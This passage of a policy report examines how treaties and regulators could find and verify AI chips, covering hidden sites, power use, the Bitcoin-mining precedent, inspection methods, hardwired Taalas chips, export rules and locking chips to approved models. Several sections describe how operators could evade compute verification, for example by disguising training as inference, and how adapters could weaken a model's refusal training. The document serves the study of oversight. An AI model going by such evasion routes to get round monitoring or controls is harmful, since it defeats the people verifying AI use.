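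Progress in GPUs is also making hidden sites smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing AI chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the work of a 10-megawatt site would need about 1.5 megawatts after four years, even if nobody used a more specialised chip.

### Racks that need no special cooling

The newest GPU racks produce a lot of heat in a small space. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives 120 to 600 kilowatts for a GPU rack and 12 to 15 kilowatts for a Taalas rack. The Taalas figure corresponds to five or six servers, each holding ten HC1 cards and drawing 2.5 kilowatts.

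Sources disagree about when air cooling stops being enough. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, while *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says liquid cooling becomes essential only above 100 kilowatts. The Taalas rack is below both limits. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, needs liquid piped directly to its chips, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

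An operator installing the newest GPUs has to find a suitable building or convert one, and the contractors and equipment suppliers will know about it. Someone with a few Taalas servers could use an ordinary server room. The contrast with older GPUs is smaller. A rack of four H100 servers draws about 40 kilowatts, and most existing data centres cool their chips with fans.

Low power density makes little difference to the heat from a large site, which depends on total power. Ten megawatts would run 4,000 Taalas servers holding 40,000 cards in total. These would fill at least 660 racks, compared with about 80 racks of GPUs at 120 kilowatts per rack, but both sites would give off the same amount of heat. The power each kind of chip needs for the same work therefore matters more than how densely the chips are packed.

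### The power needed for the same work

Confusing a chip's speed for one user with its total output can exaggerate how much power hardwired chips save. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a paper on the automated design of inference chips, divides each chip's single-user speed by its power. The HC1 gets about 68 tokens per second per watt and the H200 gets 0.3, so the HC1 looks about 200 times as efficient.

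However, the H200 can serve many users at once with the same 700 watts. At its estimated total output of 37,000 tokens per second, it produces about 53 tokens per second per watt, which reduces the HC1's efficiency advantage from 200 times to about 1.3 times. The paper's power figures also favour the H200, because they include only the GPU's own power for the H200 but a full share of the server's power for the HC1. With a share of server power included for both, the HC1 is about 2.4 times as efficient.

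Even this comparison assumes that an HC1 serves one user at a time. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes another inference chip, points out that Taalas has not published how many users the chip serves at once, so nobody can calculate the energy per token from the company's figures. If the chip can serve several users at full speed, its real advantage is larger.

A larger model shows how this uncertainty affects a search. Taalas claims that 30 chips could run DeepSeek R1 at about 12,000 tokens per second for each user. Wccftech reports that the company has already done this, but *Taalas HC1*, from the newsletter The Kaitchup, calls it a simulation. A simulation is much more plausible. According to The Next Platform, when Taalas published the figure, it was still planning to let customers spread a model over several cards later in the year. Thirty HC1s could also hold only 240 billion of R1's 671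 billion weights. To fit R1 on 30 chips, each would have to hold about 22 billion weights, slightly more than Taalas plans for its next generation.

Thirty chips would draw 7.5 kilowatts if each used as much power as an HC1 does in a server. A server with eight H200s can also hold R1 and draws about 10 kilowatts. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives that figure for an H100 server, and the H200 has the same power rating. The hardwired system would therefore use about a quarter less power. At the HC1's present density, however, the model would need 84 chips, which would draw about 21 kilowatts, twice as much as the GPU server.

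Someone who wants to run a single hidden copy of R1 therefore gains little from hardwired chips, because one GPU server is already practically impossible to find.

Power matters more to an operator with thousands of users. Suppose a hidden service has to produce one million tokens per second, enough for 20,000 people at 50 tokens per second each. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measured 1,779 tokens per second per GPU at that per-user speed on Nvidia's B300, a newer GPU than the H200. The service would need 562 B300s, or 71 eight-GPU servers. Nvidia rates each server at about 14 kilowatts, so the service would need about 1 megawatt, or more if it used H200s.

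The test used about 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 tokens of answer. If the measured figure includes the prompts, only one token in nine belongs to an answer, and the service would need nine times as many GPUs.

The estimate for the hardwired system is similarly uncertain. If each set of 30 chips served one user at a time, it would produce 12,000 tokens per second, and the service would need 84 sets. But Taalas plans to pass the work from card to card, so one user's token would occupy only one card at a time. In principle, 30 users could then share a set without slowing each other down. The number might be lower in practice, because the chips also need memory for each user's conversation.

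| System producing one million tokens per second | Assumption | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Measured output includes only answers | 562 | About 1 MW |
| Nvidia B300 | Measured output includes prompts | About 5,060 | About 8.9 MW |
| Hardwired chips | Each set of 30 serves one user | 2,520 | 630 kW |
| Hardwired chips | Each set of 30 serves 30 users | 90 | 22.5 kW |

The saving could be as little as a third or as much as several hundredfold. At the low end, a site using Taalas's chips would be about as hard to find as one using GPUs. At the high end, two racks of hardwired chips in an ordinary building would replace a GPU facility near the 10-megawatt limit of satellite searches. A regulator could resolve much of this uncertainty by measuring a working system's power use and total output together.

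Speed for one user matters, even though it is a poor guide to power. GPUs can reach higher speeds only by giving up most of their total output. In one test by SemiAnalysis, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. At 12,000 tokens per second, a model would write in one hour what takes ten days at 50 tokens per second. If long chains of reasoning make a model more dangerous, a small hidden set of hardwired chips could pose a risk that a hidden GPU server of the same size could not.

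This matters less for a treaty that restricts only training, since a secret training project would still need GPUs, TPUs or similar chips, and the power and cooling to run them.

### What happened to Bitcoin-mining machines

Bitcoin mining is the best precedent for single-purpose chips in wide circulation. Mining chips repeat one calculation, called a hash, with different inputs until a result falls below a target, and they are useless for almost anything else. The first miner to find such a result adds a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins. Bitmain's Antminer S19 Pro, a typical mining machine of the early 2020s, drew about 3.25 kilowatts and used air cooling, so its power and cooling needs were closer to those of a Taalas server than a modern GPU rack.

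China once had most of these machines. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China did about 75 per cent of the world's mining in September 2019. The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and over the next few weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. That September, national agencies banned mining throughout the country.

Cambridge based its estimates on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can estimate where a miner's machines are from their internet addresses. Several pools gave Cambridge their totals for each country, and Cambridge assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. Miners who disguised their addresses could distort the results. Cambridge doubted its high figures for Germany and Ireland, where it knew of little large-scale mining.

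By this method, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 22 per cent in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge thought many had probably kept mining and hidden their location until they felt safer. The estimate of zero was therefore almost certainly wrong, and it came from data that miners had reason to falsify.

Mining in China continued for years after the ban. In November 2025 Reuters reported an estimate that China had about 14 per cent of the world total, the third-largest share, and the analytics company CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The ban drove a large part of the industry abroad, but after four years a powerful government had not eliminated the rest. Some local officials may have known about the mines and tolerated them, so the continued mining is better evidence that a ban is hard to enforce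 than that the machines are hard to find.

The United States had trouble counting even legal cryptocurrency mines. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its list of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. To get better figures, the EIA began a compulsory survey of miners' energy use in early 2024 under an emergency procedure. The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas industry association sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the survey. In March the EIA agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received.

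The lawsuit concerned the EIA's use of the emergency procedure, and the agency could still propose an ordinary survey. A government that suddenly ordered the owners of AI chips to declare them could face a similar challenge. It would do better to establish clear legal powers before it needs the information.

Electricity companies have had more success against cryptocurrency miners who steal power. A utility can measure the electricity that passes through a local transformer and subtract what its customers' meters record. A large gap suggests that somebody has bypassed a meter. The Malaysian government said in 2025 that investigators had found nearly 14,000 premises using stolen electricity for mining since 2020, and that the theft had cost the national utility about $1.1 billion.

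Heat can also lead investigators to a small site, though they can't tell from the heat what is inside. In May 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided a suspected cannabis farm after a drone detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 mining machines running on stolen electricity.

Utilities that compare transformer and meter readings to find stolen electricity would probably catch fewer hidden AI chips than cryptocurrency miners. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so stealing it can make an unprofitable machine profitable. Someone with a valuable secret model can pay the bill, and the two readings will then agree. If hardwired chips also use less power, the bill may not look unusual.

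### What Bitcoin's ledger reveals

Bitcoin has another advantage for trackers that AI lacks. Anyone can estimate the total computing power of all the world's miners from the public ledger. The network regularly adjusts a number called the difficulty, D, so that miners find a block about every 600 seconds. Finding one takes about D × 2^32 attempts on average, so

attempts per second = D × 2^32 / 600

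When the Chinese Bitcoin mines shut down, blocks began to arrive more slowly. On 3 July 2021, the network cut the mining difficulty by about 28 per cent, the largest reduction in its history. Without visiting a mine or asking anyone for data, observers could see that roughly half of the world's mining power had gone offline since May.

Investigators can use the ledger to work out the total number of mining attempts and compare it with the number made by the mines they know about. If the known mines account for only 80 per cent of the attempts, unknown mines must be making the other 20 per cent, though the ledger doesn't show where they are. Scher and Thiergart note that the mining calculations can also confirm that computers declared as miners really are mining, because a valid result is easy to check and takes a known amount of work on average.

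AI chips leave no such public record. Only the users and the electricity company can tell whether a rack of HC1s is running. The closest substitute for a ledger is to count all the chips that factories have made and subtract those that trackers can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten attempt this with Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and nearly 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

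A limit of a million undeclared chips is far too high to rule out a secret training project. For hardwired chips, the same calculation would need production figures from TSMC. It would be reassuring only if it left extremely few chips unaccounted for, since 30 chips of the next generation could run a model the size of DeepSeek R1.

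## Establishing what the chips are used for

An inspector who has found a data centre and counted its chips still has to work out what they are computing. This is difficult with GPUs because the same hardware can train and run any model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model to benefit society takes the same chips as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but the inspectors can sample the uranium.

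Training and inference are hard to tell apart from outside because both consist mainly of multiplication and addition. An inspector therefore needs records of the work, measurements of the chips while they run, or trusted software on the chips.

### Proposals for checking a GPU's work

In Shavit's method, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, and the operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector later picks chips at random and asks for the transcripts that match their saved weights. The two sides then repeat parts of the training on a computer they both trust, to confirm that the transcript produces those weights. To protect the operator's secrets, the method shows the inspector only hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the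 file.

Shavit's method covers large training runs on data-centre chips. It leaves out small runs and inference because checking them would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

Scher and Thiergart extend the idea to a data centre's whole workload, an approach they call compute accounting. The operator has to explain enough of the chips' time that the rest could not add up to a forbidden training run. In practice, that may be nearly all of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could do that many in about 28 hours, so an operator with this many chips would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of their time over a year.

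Small discrepancies between declared and actual chip use matter. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared run can involve more operations than the result requires. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit this, for example by declaring the repeated calculations but skipping them and using the time for something else.

Measuring how the chips run would reveal less about the operator's secrets than reading its code. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar data with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. But the operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and no one has systematically tested such software against operators who were. Scher and Thiergart think a state could make training look like inference by running it 20 per cent slower. They suggest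 letting an inspector read the code briefly while recording the chips' power use during approved work. Afterwards the inspector would need only the power readings, and would investigate if they no longer matched the recording.

An inspector could also limit the connections between groups of chips, since training needs far more communication than text inference does. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, although better methods for training over slow connections could weaken it.

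Trusted software would give the most detailed account of what the chips are used for. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area that can certify which code it ran, but Ansari notes that this feature did not work for jobs spread over several GPUs, which includes all frontier training. The H100 also has counters, designed for finding faults, that record how many operations it performs, but someone who controls the firmware may be able to alter them.

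*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six sources of evidence: security features on the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each could expose a violation independently, a cheating state would have to defeat them all. The methods that depend on people need little preparation, though they may fail if everyone involved is loyal. A state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers solve several remaining problems.

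| Method | What the inspector needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the site and reading the code | Access to both | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff and legal protection for them | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Control of cables and network equipment | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Comparing power use with that of approved work | Sensors and brief access to the code | Less than 2 years |
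| Repeating part of the declared work | Records and a computer both sides trust | At least 2 years |
| New chips with strong security features | Designs that both sides trust | 2 to 5 years, including time to replace older chips |

The estimates in years are Scher and Thiergart's from November 2024. Progress since then seems slow. Ansari's April 2026 review still lists tamper-resistant operation counters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model among the methods that need research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying and verifying the work of AI chips as unsolved.

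For this reason the draft treaty would begin with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and add on-chip methods later. It would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Again at half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22, above which the treaty requires approval for a training run. The size limit would therefore hold back large secret runs much better than small ones.

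### What each kind of chip can contribute to training

Establishing what a TPU is used for is as hard as it is for a GPU, because both can train and run the same range of models. Google, for example, has trained Gemini on groups of 4,096 TPUs spread over several data centres. Shavit's scheme treats the two kinds of chip alike. An inspector would need firmware and trusted software made for TPUs, but would interpret the resulting evidence in the same way.

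Chips such as the Groq LPU and Etched's system should have fewer possible uses than general-purpose GPUs. Scher and Thiergart say that some inference chips carry out operations in a fixed order and lack those needed for backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that training requires.

Memory is another obstacle. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, its correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion weights would need 1,120 gigabytes, before counting any intermediate results. Eight H200s could barely hold this, but it would take 2,240 Groq 3 LPUs. Running the finished model at one byte per weight would take 140 LPUs.

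The label "inference chip" on a data sheet is much weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post describing how to train on Amazon's Inferentia, a chip sold for inference. A capable state could also work around the missing operations, for example by using training methods that avoid the backward pass. These methods make small random changes to the weights and keep those that improve the results. They are usually inefficient for large models, but they need only the calculations that an inference chip can do.

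An inference chip can also do much of the work in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and error:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A program or another model grades them.
3. A training computer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.
4. The operator loads the new weights onto the chips that write the answers, and the process starts again.

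Writing the answers is ordinary inference, so LPUs could do it while a smaller group of GPUs did the third step. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every answer, the LPUs do a quarter of the arithmetic. If it writes 16 answers to each problem and learns only from the best one, the LPUs do about 84 per cent.

Inference done as part of training can take enough operations to matter under a treaty. If a model with 70 billion weights writes 16 answers of 5,000 tokens to each of a million problems, it performs about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, slightly more than the draft treaty's threshold for approval. An inspector who ignored inference chips would miss all of these operations, so a treaty should state that they count towards training.

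Frequent changes of weights would be a warning sign, because a chip that serves customers may run the same model for weeks, while one that helps with reinforcement learning needs new weights after every update or every few updates. Firmware could log a hash of the weights at each load. Limiting connection speeds would also help by slowing the delivery of new weights. At the 85 kilobytes per second that a group of chips needs for text inference, 70 gigabytes of weights would take nine and a half days to arrive. But an adapter 1 per cent as large would take little more than two hours, so the operator could avoid most of the delay by training only an adapter.

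The same method could make a hardwired chip useful in reinforcement learning. The HC1 cannot load new weights for its base model, but a training computer could keep improving an adapter and send each version to the HC1. The HC1 would then use it to write the next set of answers. The training computer would need its own copy of the base model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, but a copy would be much harder to get for a buyer who had only a chip with a secret model inside.

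A hardwired chip can also produce training data. In distillation, one model answers many questions and a second model learns to imitate its answers. At Taalas's claimed speed of 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day. Ansari lists distillation as a loophole in training limits, because the second model acquires abilities that would have taken more computing to learn from scratch. Answers from a small, old model are of little use for this, but those from a hardwired frontier model could be excellent training data. The second model would still have to be trained on GPUs, TPUs or similar chips, so an inspector could look for the training there.

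| Chip | Ordinary training | Trial answers for reinforcement learning | Training data for another model | What an inspector learns by identifying the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or TPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little about its use |
| Groq LPU or Etched system | Not designed for it | Yes, with regular changes of weights | Yes | Probably inference, but not which model |
| Taalas HC1 | No | Only if the changes fit in an adapter | Yes | The base model, but not the adapter or the purpose |

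### Limits on training and limits on inference

If a treaty limits only training, chips that cannot train could greatly reduce inspectors' work. Inference made up 60 to 90 per cent of AI computing in the older estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected. Nvidia's licence for Groq's technology, AMD's purchase of Taalas and Amazon's new SRAM chip suggest that the industry expects demand for inference to stay high. If 60 per cent of computing ran on chips that could not train, inspectors could concentrate on the other 40 per cent.

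This would require strong evidence about the chips. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with states that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take 100 times as long, so an inference chip that made training only five times slower would not be enough. Governments could pay a skilled team to try to train models on LPUs and Etched's systems and publish how much slower they were than GPUs. The standard could be lower for domestic rules, since companies have fewer resources than states and more employees who might report them.

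The HC1 meets the standard more easily because no software can rewrite its mask ROM. A regulator could leave such chips out of the training accounts with little risk, as long as it checked for adapters and knew where large amounts of the chips' output went.

If the concern is inference by capable models, knowing that a chip is an LPU hardly helps, because the owner can load a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one. The chip will also run that model faster than a GPU would. Barnett considers inference much harder to restrain than training, because governments would have to monitor even small clusters. They would then have to either detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that the chips ran only approved models.

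Detecting forbidden work is particularly difficult on any chip that runs a general language model, whether it is an HC1 or a GPU. Scher and Thiergart say that physical measurements of a model answering questions about sports would look very similar to those of the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. An inspector would have to examine the text itself, which customers may want to keep private, or trust a program to examine it.

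Hardwired chips are better suited to the other task, confirming which model is running. But this helps only with chips the inspectors know about. An operator could show them a room full of HC1s running a harmless model and keep a GPU server elsewhere to run a dangerous one.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes limits on training, checks on cloud customers, and controls on inference that would restrict which questions people can put to a model, how many they can ask, and who can ask them. A company could apply these inference controls to a model it offers over the internet, but if it sold the model on a hardwired chip, the buyer could ask anything without the company's knowledge.

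### A model that nobody can change

Hardwired chips could solve a problem in testing models for dangerous abilities. A developer might give evaluators a safe version of a model and then deploy a different one. According to Scher and Thiergart, one of the main difficulties in checking another country's models is proving that the deployed model is the one that was tested. If evaluators tested an HC1, their results would apply to every chip made with the same masks, provided that none had an adapter.

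An inspector could confirm which model the chip runs by sending it a fixed set of prompts with the adapter switched off and comparing its answers with those of a reference chip. A computer with a copy of the model could imitate those answers, so the inspector would also have to make sure they came from the chip. The speed of the reply might help, since few other machines could answer as fast as an HC1.

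Adapters are the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that a capable model might be unable to do certain dangerous tasks until someone fine-tunes it. An adapter could provide that fine-tuning, and it can also weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would therefore have to record a hash of each adapter. A chipmaker could instead leave out the memory that holds adapters, but customers would then have no way to adjust the model.

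The features that help the inspector also make it impossible to replace a flawed model on the chip. If researchers find a new way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, a company that runs the model on GPUs can retrain it and replace the old version the same day. The owner of an HC1 can add an adapter or a filter that blocks certain requests, but nobody can force an owner to use either. The authorities would have to collect the chips to withdraw the model itself.

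In one respect this is better than the situation with GPUs, where a state that deletes a model cannot prove it. An inspector can count destroyed HC1s and compare the number with the foundry's records. But Taalas has to receive the weights as a file before it can design the wiring, so other copies of the weights may remain after every chip is destroyed.

Exporting a hardwired chip also exports a working model, which the foreign buyer can use immediately without seeing the weights. A buyer of a GPU still has to obtain weights, and the owner of a secret model can try to protect them.

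A chipmaker could reduce these risks by adding an off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through a chip, each of which stops part of it from working unless the owner regularly obtains a new licence. If a hardwired model proved dangerous, the licensing authority could stop issuing licences and the chips would stop working. The design is still only a proposal, and faults in the circuits could disable legitimate chips.

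### Whether current rules cover weights in silicon

None of the current American export rules discussed so far covers a chip because of the model inside it. BIS classifies chips by their hardware, so an HC1 would have the same classification whether its model was harmless or could help design a pathogen.

The closest American rule was the export classification for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which President Trump scrapped in May 2025, as Chatham House notes. The classification exempted models whose weights anyone could download, so it would not have covered Llama 3.1 8B. It might have covered a secret model on a hardwired chip, but the exporter could have argued that it was selling a chip rather than weights.

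The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, as worded in June, also define chips by their hardware. The phrase "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" might bring some hardwired chips under both Acts, but the test is similarity to other chips, regardless of what the hardwired models can do.

The EU's AI Act may cover models hardwired into chips. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose but create no duties, states that a company may place a model on the market as a "physical copy", and a hardwired chip seems to fit that description. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would then have the same duties whether it sold the model on a chip or over the internet. But those duties concern testing, reporting and reducing risks, and the Act does not limit exports.

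If governments control the export of some model weights again, they should state that the rule applies to weights in any form, including a chip's wiring. Otherwise a company barred from sending a model abroad as a file might be able to send it as a chip. The licence application for a hardwired chip should name the model and include the results of any tests for dangerous abilities.

### Allowing only approved models

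Governments could go further and require chips to run only models that they have approved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that future licences could be valid only for particular weights or types of work. On a GPU, the check might go as follows:

1. A regulator tests a model and signs a hash of its weights.
2. The operator loads the model, and a protected circuit on the chip calculates the hash again.
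3. The chip runs the model only if the two hashes match and the signature is genuine.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that restrictions of this kind would take two to six years to develop. The restrictions would also have to apply to nearly all chips capable of running a dangerous model. They think this might be feasible, though very difficult, if such a model needed more than about 64 of the most advanced chips, but probably impossible if it ran on home computers.

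*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a related method called model locking, in which the training chips encrypt the weights and only authorised chips can decrypt them. This would stop a thief from running a locked model on ordinary hardware, but the owner of an ordinary chip could still run some other dangerous model.

For a hardwired chip, the regulator could approve the weights before the foundry made the masks. This check would need no new security circuit, and no attacker could bypass it by changing the chip's software. TSMC already has to examine large chips under the January 2025 foundry rule, so a government could also require it to ask which model a chip contains. The designer would have to prove that the wiring matched the approved weights.

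Cost is an obvious objection. An operator with hardwired chips has to buy new ones to switch to a better model, while switching on a GPU costs almost nothing. Llama 3.1 8B was already about a year and a half old when Taalas presented the HC1. A company that replaced its model every year would also have to replace its chips every year and pay for secure disposal of the old ones. Companies would probably accept this only for models they expected to use for a long time, or if the chips were much cheaper to run than GPUs.

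Obsolescence would matter less under a treaty that halted the development of more capable models, since there would be few better ones to switch to. Barnett wants people to keep using existing systems under such a regime, and hardwired chips would be one way to allow that. But governments would have to order the chips well in advance. Scher and Thiergart make this point about inference-only chips in general. These would have to make up a large share of all AI chips before they could play a major part in verification.

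Misuse of an approved model is harder to prevent. A general model that is safe for most people to use may still help a skilled criminal write malicious software. Filters on the server could block some requests, but the owner of a hardwired chip controls the server and could remove the filters. If the maker built the filter into the chip, nobody could improve it when users found a way around it.

Approval also depends on tests that remain unreliable. Scher and Thiergart say that present methods can establish some of what a model can do, but not how it is inclined to behave. Faster chips make this worse, because some models become more capable when they do more reasoning. A model that seemed safe after a minute of reasoning on a GPU could, by Taalas's figures, write more than 70 times as much in a minute on an HC1. Regulators would therefore have to test it at the speed of the chip that would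 run it.

Whoever approved the models would also gain a great deal of power over what people could do with AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses a verification system to enforce rules. This would make it harder for one government to ban a rival's models, but any party whose consent was required could also delay replacing a faulty model.
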